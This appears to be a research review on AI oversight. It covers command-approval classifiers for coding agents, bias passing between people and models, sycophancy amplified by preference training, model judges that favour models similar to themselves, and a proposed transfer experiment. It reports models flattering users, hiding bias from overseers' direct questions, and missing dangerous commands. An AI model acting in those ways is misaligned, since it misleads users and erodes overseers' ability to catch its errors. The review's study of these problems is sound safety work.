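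Making a checker stricter doesn't necessarily make it better at telling harmful actions from safe ones. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes a way of adjusting language models that changed how readily they acted without significantly changing how well they recognised when to act. Better evidence can improve a checker's ability to tell the difference. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives an automated approver a report of the effects. With this system, 6.7% of tasks on one benchmark ended in harm, compared with at least 14.8% for six existing systems. On another benchmark, which the researchers built themselves, it blocked 1.0% of the safe tasks. Such reports could also help human reviewers, since many approval prompts now show them only the command.

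Data from real use are harder to interpret than these tests. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode, it found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. But users chose their own mode, and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The percentages are also of flagged sessions only, so a mode would look safer if it produced many trivial flags. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic's customers, presents denials in about 10% of one company's sessions as evidence that the classifier works, but a denial rate, like an approval rate, does not show whether the decisions were right.

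The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he stresses that it missed 11% of dangerous commands and asks for independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resistance to attacks. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action, and still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Such review adds protection only when people catch what the classifier misses. The testers in the trial caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, so using both checks would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

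## Whether errors pass between people and models

A second check only helps with mistakes that the checker does not also make, and people and some language models share several errors, including anchoring and recency bias. When both show the same error, one may have caused it in the other (bias transfer), both may have picked it up from a common source, or each may have developed it independently.

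### What evidence would favour each explanation

Suppose an analyst and a language model both expect shares that rose last month to keep rising. If the analyst learned this from the model, changing the model's forecasts should change the analyst's. An experimenter could randomly assign analysts to work with the biased model or a corrected one, then compare the forecasts the analysts make alone.

If the model and the analysts both picked up the error from financial commentary, correcting the model would not affect the analysts. But a model trained without that commentary should make the error less often, and so should analysts who have never read it.

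Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, cite an experiment by Addison Wu and colleagues in which language models developed biases towards novel social groups, even though the researchers controlled for the candidates' quality. Nobody had written about these groups, so the models must have developed the biases independently rather than copying them from people. One plausible cause is that a model has good luck with its first choice from one group and then keeps choosing from that group.

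Resemblance alone is weak evidence for any of the three, especially when the error is a natural one to make. An arbitrary error is more informative. Two students who give the same strange wrong answer in an exam are more likely to have copied than two who make the same common slip. Experimenters can therefore plant an error that people would not make by themselves and check whether it spreads.

### Pretraining and instruction data

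People's errors could enter a language model in pretraining or in post-training. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) compared these stages using two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose tuned versions differed in some of their biases. Developers had tuned OLMo on Tulu-2, a set of conversations with an assistant, and T5 on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues tuned each pretrained model on both datasets, a method they call cross-tuning. Models tuned on the same data should have similar biases if the biases come from the instruction data, while versions of the same pretrained model should have similar biases if they come from pretraining.

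Chance also affects the result, because the order of the training examples and the starting values of the new parameters are random. The researchers therefore ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which gave 12 models. A difference between datasets means little unless it is larger than the variation between runs that differ only in their seed. Some biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of this variation.

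The researchers gave each model a score between −1 and 1 on each of 32 biases, including anchoring. The score compares the model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to one designed to trigger the bias. To trigger anchoring, for instance, a prompt might first ask whether the model intends to allocate more than 74% of a budget. The researchers then measured how far apart the models' sets of scores were.

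| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| Instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| Random assignment | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

Versions of the same pretrained model were about 11% closer to each other than to the other models, compared with 4% for models that shared instruction data, so pretraining mattered more. A silhouette score is near 0 when groups overlap and near 1 when they are compact and far apart. Grouping by pretrained model scored only 0.104, so other factors caused much of the variation within each group.

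The biases were not always visible before tuning. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, the pretrained OLMo and T5 scored 0.04 and −0.03, while their original tuned versions scored −0.32 and 0.50. After cross-tuning, most models were still biased in the direction associated with their pretrained model. Tuning brought out the bias, but its direction depended mostly on the pretrained model.

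OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the training text may not explain why their biases differ. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, which both have about 7 billion parameters, but other developers had tuned those versions under less controlled conditions. Even if the text is responsible, the models may not have learned the biases from people's errors in it. Testing this would require pretraining otherwise identical models on texts with different amounts of human error, which is expensive.

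### Training on people's judgements

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people looked at arrays of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image classifier on these 5,000 judgements. When tested on 300 new arrays, it classified 65% of them as more sad.

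To find out why the bias grew, they trained the classifier on other sets of labels. The table shows by how many percentage points the share of "sad" answers exceeded 50%.

| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Excess of "sad" in labels | Excess of "sad" in classifier's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Correct labels with 3% switched to "sad" | 97% | 3 | 3 |
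| People's judgements | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random labels, slightly more of them "sad" | 50% | 3 | 50 |

The experiment is direct evidence that bias can pass from people to a model, because the bias nearly disappeared when the researchers replaced people's judgements with correct labels. It also shows that noise determines how much the bias grows. If the labels are random but 53% of them are "sad", the picture doesn't help predict the label, so a classifier that always picks the more probable label will choose "sad" 100% of the time. A classifier that chose labels in proportion to their probabilities would choose "sad" only 53% of the time. A language model that always gives its most probable answer could amplify people's errors in the same way, though the experiment did not test one.

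### Preference training

Itzhak and colleagues swapped only instruction data, which consist of requests and example answers. They did not test preference training, in which people compare answers and developers tune the model towards the kind those people prefer. The comparison of base models with their chat versions showed that post-training as a whole can change how strongly a model leans towards answering yes, but it did not isolate preference training either.

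Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy, is an obvious candidate for an error that comes from people's preferences. In a common form of preference training, developers fit a reward model that predicts which answers raters will choose. They then tune the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case,

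new odds = old odds × e^(difference in reward / β)

where a smaller β allows the model to move further. Suppose raters choose an answer that agrees with them over an equally good one that does not 60% of the time. The difference in reward is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the model starts at even odds and β is 1, it will agree 60% of the time, just as the raters prefer. If β is 0.1, the odds rise to about 58 to 1, and it will agree 98% of the time. As with the image classifier, a slight preference in the data can become a nearly universal habit.

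*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 paper in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic responses are common in leading AI models and increase users' trust in them and preference for them. The responses also made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts with others. If raters share this preference, preference training will reward sycophancy. But models could also learn to agree from pretraining text, so users' preference for agreement does not establish the source of sycophancy. A stronger test would be to train one copy of a model on ratings from people who reward agreement and another on ratings from people who reward accuracy, then compare how often each copy endorses a user's mistake.

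Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that training on human preferences may spread bias. Their commentary contains no new data, and one of them owns shares in a company that works on reducing bias in AI. Their main example is a study in which models described African Americans positively when asked directly, but assigned speakers of African American English to lower-status jobs than speakers of standard English who said the same thing. They argue that preference training teaches models to give unbiased answers to direct questions without removing the underlying association. This suggests that training can hide a bias from an overseer who asks about it directly, but it does not suggest that the raters passed the bias to the models.

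### From models to people

Glickman and Sharot also tested transfer in the opposite direction. A new group of 50 people judged 300 arrays of faces. After each judgement, they saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. The share of "sad" answers among their initial judgements rose from 49.9% before they worked with the classifier to 56.3% while they worked with it, and reached 61.4% in the last of six blocks. Simple copying cannot explain the rise, because people made each initial judgement before they saw the classifier's answer for that array.

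Other groups saw answers from people who had learned the task from the first group's judgements. The researchers also told some groups that the classifier was a person, or that people's answers came from an AI. Each group had 50 participants.

| Source of the answers | Described as | Rise in initial "sad" judgements (percentage points) | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
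| Classifier | AI | 6.4 | 33% |
| Classifier | Person | 3.9 | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 | 32% |
| People | Person | 0.9 | 11% |

The label strongly affected whether people changed an answer on the spot. Their initial judgements on later questions depended more on the answers they had seen than on the label, although the label influenced how the bias developed over time. Glickman and Sharot conclude that interacting with AI amplifies bias more than interacting with other people does. However, the classifier's answer was "sad" 65% of the time, compared with about 55% for the human partners, so people working with the classifier had a stronger bias to learn from. A group of people as biased as the classifier might have had a similar effect.

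Glickman and Sharot acknowledge that adopting the bias may also have been reasonable. If participants thought the AI was better at the task, its answers were useful evidence about where to draw the line between sad and happy.

The first group had the bias towards "sad" without any help, so other people could have developed it independently. The researchers avoided this problem in another experiment, in which 120 people estimated the percentage of dots moving to the right. One algorithm overestimated the percentage by about 25 points on average. People's own estimates were 0.6 points too high before they used it and 2.7 points too high while they did. In a further sample of 50 people who used only this algorithm, the induced bias averaged 5 points and grew over time. Because the researchers had chosen the direction of the error, a common source or independent discovery can't easily explain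 why people adopted it.

The effect on people's estimates was much smaller than the algorithm's own error. Through the same process, an accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, and the improvement replicated in another sample of 50. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them about equally. Asking people whether an AI has affected their judgement may therefore miss the effect.

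Evidence from a different team supports the same conclusion. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe hiring experiments by Wilson and colleagues in which people who worked with a moderately biased language model almost exactly matched its racial preferences. They resisted only when the bias was extreme. They could see the model's recommendations while choosing, so the result shows that they followed its advice, but not that they would keep making the same choices without it.

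### Errors after the AI is gone

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested whether people keep making an AI's errors after it stops giving advice. Participants classified images of invented tissue samples as positive or negative for a fictitious disease, based on whether each sample had more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI misclassified every sample with 40% dark and 60% light cells and classified all the others correctly.

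In an experiment with 199 people, half had an AI's advice for the first 60 trials. This group misclassified 35% of the 40/60 samples, compared with 6% in the group without advice. Both groups then classified 25 more samples alone. The group that had worked with the AI still misclassified 18% of the 40/60 samples, compared with 5% in the other group.

A second experiment, with 197 people, found even less recovery. One group's error rate was 37% with the AI and 33% after the researchers withdrew it. Another group did the task alone first and misclassified only 7% of the 40/60 samples, but their error rate rose to 37% when the AI began to give advice. About 81% of the participants in this experiment said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice.

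Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may have needed time to start looking carefully again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. The pattern of errors favours the second explanation. Samples with 60% dark and 40% light cells are as close to an even split as the ones the AI got wrong, so careless people should have misclassified those too. In the experiment with 199 people, those who had worked with the AI misclassified only 2% of these samples in the second phase. They also tended to sort new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells in the direction of the AI's error. Some of them seem to have moved the line between positive and negative, which is a change of criterion.

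Vicente and Matute repeated the test in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), with the AI's error moved to the 60/40 samples. In the last of the paper's three experiments, 243 people worked without AI, with AI, or with AI after reading a general warning that such systems can be biased.

| Group | Errors on the AI's problem samples, first phase | Errors on the same kind of sample, second phase without AI |
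|---|---|---|
| AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI, with warning | 32% | 15% |
| No AI in either phase | 4% | 6% |

The persistence effect appeared again for a different kind of sample, so the original result is unlikely to have come from something peculiar to the 40/60 images. A replication by another team would be stronger evidence.

The evidence for the warning is weaker. Vicente and Matute conclude that it made the bias less persistent, because only the unwarned group made significantly more errors in the second phase than the group without AI. But the difference between the unwarned and warned groups (24% and 15%), which measures the warning's effect, was not significant. Their previous experiment, with 198 people, supports the warning more directly, because people who read it made significantly fewer errors across both phases than those who did not.

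In all these experiments, the second phase was short and began immediately after the first, so they show only that errors persist for minutes after the advice stops. The participants were not physicians and had only just learned the task. An experienced radiologist might be less likely to adopt a new rule from a machine, or might return to the old one sooner.

### Errors that return to the training data

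If models learn errors from people and people learn errors from models, the two effects could form a loop. Beck and colleagues describe one way this could happen. Companies often have an AI suggest labels for documents or images, pay people to correct them, and then train the next model on the result. Any wrong suggestion that the reviewers accept becomes training data. Beck and colleagues cite evidence that the errors left by this process are more systematic than those people make when they label everything themselves. Checking whether reviewers agree will not reliably expose these errors, because reviewers who saw the same wrong suggestion may all have accepted it.

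Marin-Llobet and colleagues go further and say that biases compound with each generation of models. Glickman and Sharot tested only part of that process, from people to a classifier and then to other people, and did not train a second classifier on the final group's judgements. Whether errors grow in practice also depends on how much correct information enters the loop. In Glickman and Sharot's tests, labels that were 97% correct passed on a 3-point bias without amplifying it.

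### Why shared errors weaken oversight

Errors that a model and its overseer have in common do harm whatever their origin. Suppose each gives a wrong answer in a share p of cases, and the correlation between their errors is r. Then

share of cases where both are wrong = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If a model and its overseer are each wrong in 20% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 4% of cases. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, both are wrong in 12%. An overseer who checks the model by working out each answer separately would catch 80% of its errors if the errors are independent, but 40% at the higher correlation, despite being equally accurate.

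Bias transfer can create this problem over time. Before working with the simulated AI, a typical participant in Vicente and Matute's experiments would have caught about 95% of its errors by applying the stated rule. After working with it, participants in the 199-person experiment would have caught about 82%.

A person's errors and a model's can be correlated because some cases are harder than others, so a correlation does not prove that errors have spread between them. For example, suppose a person and a model make no mistakes on half of the cases and each make mistakes on 40% of the other half, independently of each other. Each is then wrong in 20% of all cases, and both are wrong in 8%, which gives a correlation of 0.25 without any transfer or common bias.

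An error is harder to notice when the model and its overseer give the same wrong answer. Suppose a contract expired in July. If the model's output gives March and the overseer thinks it was May, the disagreement reveals a problem even though both are wrong. If the overseer also thinks it was March, nothing prompts a further check.

### Models that judge other models

Developers increasingly use language models to grade and supervise other models, which makes correlated errors between models important. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity as

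similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, they would both be right on 49% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on another 3%, so they would agree on 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, they exceed the expected agreement by 0.24 out of a possible 0.48, which gives a similarity of 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option. Unlike a simple count of the questions both get wrong, it treats different wrong answers as a disagreement.

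Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' responses to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 after accounting for the judged model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

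Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with interviewers who favour candidates like themselves, but it could arise without favouritism. A judge without the correct answer has to rely on its own knowledge, so it will tend to approve a mistake that it would also have made. The result for oversight is the same either way, and choosing a judge other than the model under test does not prevent it.

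The judge may do even worse if it reads the answer before forming its own. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a source that is sometimes wrong does most harm when its errors match the wrong answer the model already finds most plausible. For example, if a source is wrong on 20% of questions and the model accepts 60% of plausible errors but only 10% of implausible ones, the model will adopt errors on 12% of questions when the source's errors are all plausible and on 2% when they are all implausible.

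Goel and colleagues also report that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. Faulty answer keys could account for part of this trend, because good models will agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong together. If 2% of a test's official answers are wrong, those errors account for only about 2 of every 30 apparent mistakes by a model that scores 70%, but 2 of every 5 by a model that scores 95%.

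Forecasts pose a similar difficulty. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecast errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. It concludes that consulting all three is only slightly more informative than consulting one. But if an error is the gap between a forecast and what happened, some of this correlation comes from events nobody could have predicted. For example, two forecasters who correctly give every coin toss a 50% chance will have perfectly correlated errors even though neither is biased.

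Voting among models can't remove errors that most of them share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a legal question wrong, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper infers from this that the group as a whole "knows" the answer, but if each question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

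Models from different companies can also make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the companies have disclosed no direct relationship between them. An overseer choosing a model as a judge should therefore compare its past mistakes with those of the model it will check.

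## An experiment that would test transfer

To test for bias transfer, an experimenter has to change the error in one party and see whether the other's error changes too. Earlier experiments did part of this. Glickman and Sharot measured people's judgements only while they were still using the biased classifier. Vicente and Matute took the AI away, but they had scripted its errors and trained no model on participants' answers.

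The experiment proposed below would test transfer in both directions with one task and one measure. It combines published methods, and its predictions are worked examples rather than results.

### From model to person

Participants would forecast computer-generated series with a persistence of 0.4, meaning that each value is, on average, 0.4 times the one before. The experimenter knows the correct forecast for such a series, and fine-tuning can change how strongly a language model overreacts to the latest value. People also make a clear error on this task. In the working-paper version of *Overreaction in Expectations* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2021), the persistence people perceived averaged 0.77 when the true persistence was 0.4. When the true persistence was 1, they perceived 0.99, so using that series would leave almost no error to study.

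The experimenter would fine-tune three copies of one open-weight model with Gao and colleagues' method, changing only the target forecasts. The overreacting copy would learn to forecast 1.0 times the latest value, the corrected copy 0.4 times and the underreacting copy 0.1 times. Gao and colleagues trained their model only towards accurate forecasts, so the experimenter would have to check on unseen series that the overreacting and underreacting copies behave as intended. Adding a little random noise to every forecast would make it harder to notice that the overreacting copy repeats the latest value.

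The overreacting assistant has to overreact more than people already do. An assistant with a perceived ρ of 0.77 would agree with the average participant, so it could not shift their forecasts even if they copied it completely.

The experimenter would randomly assign each participant to one of the three assistants or to none. Everyone would then go through three stages of 40 forecasts, with a new series in each:

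1. Participants forecast alone.
2. Participants enter a forecast, see the assistant's, and enter a final forecast. Those without an assistant also enter two forecasts, so that everyone gets a second look.
3. Participants forecast alone again.

The outcome is the change in each person's perceived ρ between the first stage and the third. Practice alone is unlikely to change perceived ρ much, because Afrouzi and colleagues found that people's forecasts stayed about as far from a good statistical forecast throughout 40 rounds. The group without an assistant would show any change from practice or tiredness.

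### What each explanation predicts

The table shows the perceived ρ that each explanation predicts for people who start at 0.77. It assumes that people who comply move halfway from their own forecast to the assistant's. For transfer, it also assumes that their perceived ρ moves one sixth of the way to the assistant's and stays there.

| Explanation | Final forecasts, overreacting assistant | Final forecasts, corrected assistant | Alone again, after overreacting assistant | Alone again, after corrected assistant |
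|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Mere compliance | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Transfer | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

The third stage distinguishes transfer from compliance, and so do the forecasts that participants enter in the second stage before they see the assistant's. These initial forecasts stay at 0.77 under compliance but drift towards the assistant's rule under transfer. Participants' final forecasts in the second stage barely distinguish the two.

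Vicente and Matute suggested that errors might persist because people need time to start looking carefully again. In this experiment, poor attention should affect all the assisted groups similarly, so it could not easily explain perceived ρ rising after the overreacting assistant and falling after the underreacting one.

A participant who trusts the assistant could still reasonably adopt its rule. The experimenter could therefore add a last series and tell participants that it comes from a different process. They would have less reason to apply what they had learned about the earlier series, so a difference between the groups would suggest that participants had picked up a habit.

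The third stage measures what Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call a "skilling effect", the difference between people who have lost an algorithm's help and people who never had it. Only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed dealt with how behaviour changes over repeated use. They also show that randomly switching help on and off between decisions can give biased estimates, because earlier help influences later decisions made without it. The proposed experiment therefore assigns each participant, rather than each forecast, to an assistant.

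Wang and Baiocchi recommend varying when people start and stop using the algorithm. Some participants could lose the assistant after 10 forecasts, some after 20 and the rest after 40. If transfer builds up with use, the lasting change should be largest in those who had the assistant longest.

### From person to model

To test transfer in the opposite direction, from people to models, the experimenter would use the forecasts participants made in the first stage, before anyone had an assistant. The experimenter would fine-tune copies of one model on the same series with three sets of target answers: the participants' forecasts, the correct forecasts, and the correct forecasts with added noise.

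Suppose the latest value is 10 and a participant with a perceived ρ of 0.77 forecasts 12. Their usual rule gives 7.7, so the other 4.3 points are scatter. The corrected answer is 4. To build the noise set, the experimenter would add the 4.3 points to the correct forecast for a different, randomly chosen round. The noise set has as much scatter as people's forecasts, but its errors are unrelated to the latest value.

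The noise group is necessary because people's forecasts both overweight the latest value and vary erratically. A model may learn less from erratic examples and so keep more of the overreaction it had before training. Suppose the original model has a perceived ρ of 1.0, and the copies end at 0.40 after training on correct forecasts, 0.50 after the noise set and 0.75 after people's forecasts. Without the noise group, the experimenter would attribute the whole difference between 0.75 and 0.40 to people's bias. But 0.10 of that 0.35 comes from noise, which leaves 0.25 as evidence of transfer.

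All the copies would start out identical, because the weights that Gao and colleagues' method adds have no effect until training changes them. But Itzhak and colleagues found that the results of training depend on the random seed, so the experimenter would need several copies for each training set, perhaps ten. Thousands of forecasts from a single copy would not be enough, because they would all share the chance effects of one training run.

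A model trained to imitate people's forecasts will probably imitate their errors on similar series. It would be more informative to find the same error in tasks outside the training data, such as series with a different persistence or forecasts of stock returns. A perceived ρ above people's own 0.77 would mean that training had amplified the bias, provided the noise group did not show a similar excess over 0.4. The experimenter could then give the model to new participants as their assistant, to test whether the bias passes from people to a model and back to people.

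### Reviewing forecasts with shared errors

In a separate session, participants would review forecasts and accept or reject each one. Some forecasts would be correct, some would contain the error that the participant reviewing them tends to make, and some would contain an equally large error in the opposite direction.

Suppose the latest value is 20, so the correct forecast is 8. A reviewer with a perceived ρ of 0.77 makes estimates that average 15.4, with a standard deviation of 5. The reviewer rejects any forecast more than 10 points from their own estimate.

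| Forecast under review | Value | Distance from reviewer's average estimate | Chance of rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error matches the reviewer's | 15.4 | 0 | 5% |
| Correct | 8.0 | 7.4 | 30% |
| Error opposes the reviewer's | 0.6 | 14.8 | 83% |

Both wrong forecasts are 7.4 points from the correct answer, but this reviewer reliably catches only the opposing error. The reviewer also rejects correct forecasts more often than forecasts that share the reviewer's own error. If people review forecasts another way, such as by checking how often the series has returned to its average, the difference between matching and opposing errors should be smaller.

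Most people overreact, so the matching errors would nearly always be overreactions. A low catch rate could then mean that overreactions look plausible to everyone, whatever their own bias. Comparing participants with high and low perceived ρ would help, but they may differ in other ways. Comparing groups that worked with different assistants would be better, because the experimenter assigned the assistants at random. If transfer weakens oversight, people who worked with the overreacting assistant should miss more overreactions. This effect may be hard to detect, because a shift of 0.1 in perceived ρ changes the reviewer's estimate by only 2 points when the latest value is 20.

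### How many participants

The main comparison is between the overreacting and the corrected assistant. Assume that individual changes in perceived ρ have a standard deviation of 0.3 and that the experimenter wants to detect a difference of 0.1 between the groups. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level if the difference is real,

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.3² / 0.1² ≈ 141.1

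which rounds up to 142, or 568 people in four groups.

The standard deviation of 0.3 is an assumption, and a pilot study should replace it with an estimate. If it were 0.4, each group would need about 250 people. Part of the variation is measurement error, which longer stages reduce. If a participant's forecasts scatter by 15 points around their own rule, the change in perceived ρ has a standard error of about 0.15 with 40 forecasts per stage and 0.22 with 20.

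A difference of 0.1 would mean that people had adopted one sixth of the assistant's rule. In Glickman and Sharot's experiments with moving dots, people took on between 8% and 20% of the algorithm's error. At 8%, the difference would be about 0.05, and the experiment would need four times as many people to detect it.

These figures do not correct for multiple comparisons. With three comparisons and a significance threshold of 0.05/3 for each, detecting a difference of 0.1 requires about 189 people per group, or 756 across the four groups. The participants' first-stage forecasts would provide about 30,000 training examples, as many as Gao and colleagues used.

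A single test across the three assisted groups could use the data more efficiently. It would measure whether the change in people's perceived ρ increases with the assistant's ρ. With 142 people per group, this test would have about 99% power if people adopted one sixth of the assistant's rule. Comparisons with the unassisted group have much less power. In the worked example, the overreacting assistant raises perceived ρ by only 0.04, which would take more than 900 people per group to detect.

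### Threats and remedies

Wording can change the results on both sides. Bini and colleagues found that a short instruction to think like a rational investor made models' answers modestly more rational, but adding useful information to that instruction did not reliably help. The experimenter should therefore test every fine-tuned copy with the same set of differently worded prompts, some asking for the next value and others for the change from the latest one.

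People also respond to how the experimenter describes an assistant. In the first experiment of *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute told some participants that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and gave a third group no figure. On the samples that the AI got wrong, participants' error rates were 13%, 20% and 29% respectively. Only the first and third groups differed significantly, and only in the second half of the assisted phase. Even so, the experiment should describe the assistant identically to every group.

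Repeated calls to a model can give different answers even if it always chooses the most probable token. Gao and colleagues note that changing how many prompts the computer processes together can cause small rounding differences that change an answer. The experimenter can avoid this by generating all the assistants' forecasts in advance and storing them.

Storing the forecasts also protects the human part of the experiment from changes to the model. Jhang recorded the exact version of each commercial model but could not verify what the provider was running under that name. An open-weight model solves this problem, because the experimenter can keep the original weights and every fine-tuned copy.

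Weak incentives may encourage participants to go along with the assistant. Afrouzi and colleagues gave 100 points for a perfect forecast and none for a forecast that was off by 20 or more, and paid a dollar for every 600 points. At a true ρ of 0.4, someone who made 40 forecasts by repeating the latest value each time would expect to earn only about 35 cents less than someone who made the best possible forecasts. Afrouzi and colleagues cite research in which people tried hard even for modest payments, but a higher rate would be safer. In the second stage, the experimenter should pay for either the first or the final forecast, chosen at random, so that participants have a reason to think before they see the assistant's answer.

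Rules for excluding participants can also distort the comparison. Vicente and Matute excluded people who misclassified more than half of the samples in the first phase, when some of them already had the AI's advice. Such a rule could remove the people the AI had influenced most. It can't have made much difference in their 2023 online experiments, where they excluded only four of 400 people. In the proposed experiment, exclusions should depend only on the first stage, before anyone has seen an assistant.

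The experimenter should also fix the smallest effect of interest in advance, at 0.1, because an effect can go in the predicted direction and still be too small to matter. In the first stage of Jhang's preregistered study, 11 of 45 planned tests confirmed the predicted direction, but only one effect exceeded the size that Jhang had set as meaningful. The experimenter also needs the threshold to conclude that transfer is absent or negligible. With 142 people per group, the margin of error is about 0.07, so an observed difference of 0.02 would rule out a true difference of 0.1, but an observed difference of 0.05 would not.

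### The closest preregistered designs

Vicente and Matute's experiments are the closest to this design, and they preregistered several of them. But their comparison groups had either no AI or the same AI with different information about it. Without a group that had used an accurate AI, it is harder to separate the effect of the AI's error from the effect of having any help. The new task would also measure how far people's judgements moved, as well as how often they were wrong.

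Biswas and colleagues preregistered their experiment on trust in a simulated assistant, but they measured what people believed about the assistant rather than the errors people made themselves. People can judge an AI's error rate fairly accurately and still make errors of their own. In Vicente and Matute's experiment on describing the AI, participants who received no figure estimated its error rate at 22%, fairly close to the true 17%, but still made errors on 19% of the problem samples after the AI was gone. Afrouzi and colleagues registered their forecasting study, but it involved no AI, and Jhang tested only models.

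### Versions for anchoring and conservatism

An experiment on the transfer of anchoring would have participants estimate unfamiliar quantities after seeing a random number. One AI assistant would give estimates that shift toward that number, and another would give estimates unaffected by it. The experiment would measure how much each person's anchoring index changes on new questions.

A person can't give independent answers to the same question under both a high and a low anchor, so the index has to compare different questions, which makes it noisy. If someone answers 20 questions with each kind of anchor and their estimates typically miss by a factor of two, the standard error of their index is about 0.27 with Jhang's anchors, which are a factor of 1.5 above and below the true value. Anchors a factor of three above and below would reduce the standard error to 0.10, but people may find such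 extreme numbers easier to dismiss.

The test for conservatism would ask participants to judge which of two bags a sample of chips came from. Assistants with update slopes of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 would give their probabilities, and the experiment would measure how much each person's update slope changed. The samples should not be too one-sided, or participants would barely distinguish the answers of the last two assistants. If the bags are 70% and 30% red and the sample has two more red chips than blue, the three assistants give the mostly red bag probabilities of 70%, 84% and 93%. With four more red chips than blue, the last two give 97% and 99%. Every stage also needs the same mix of strong and weak samples. People's update slopes depend on the strength of the evidence, so a change in the mix could look like transfer.
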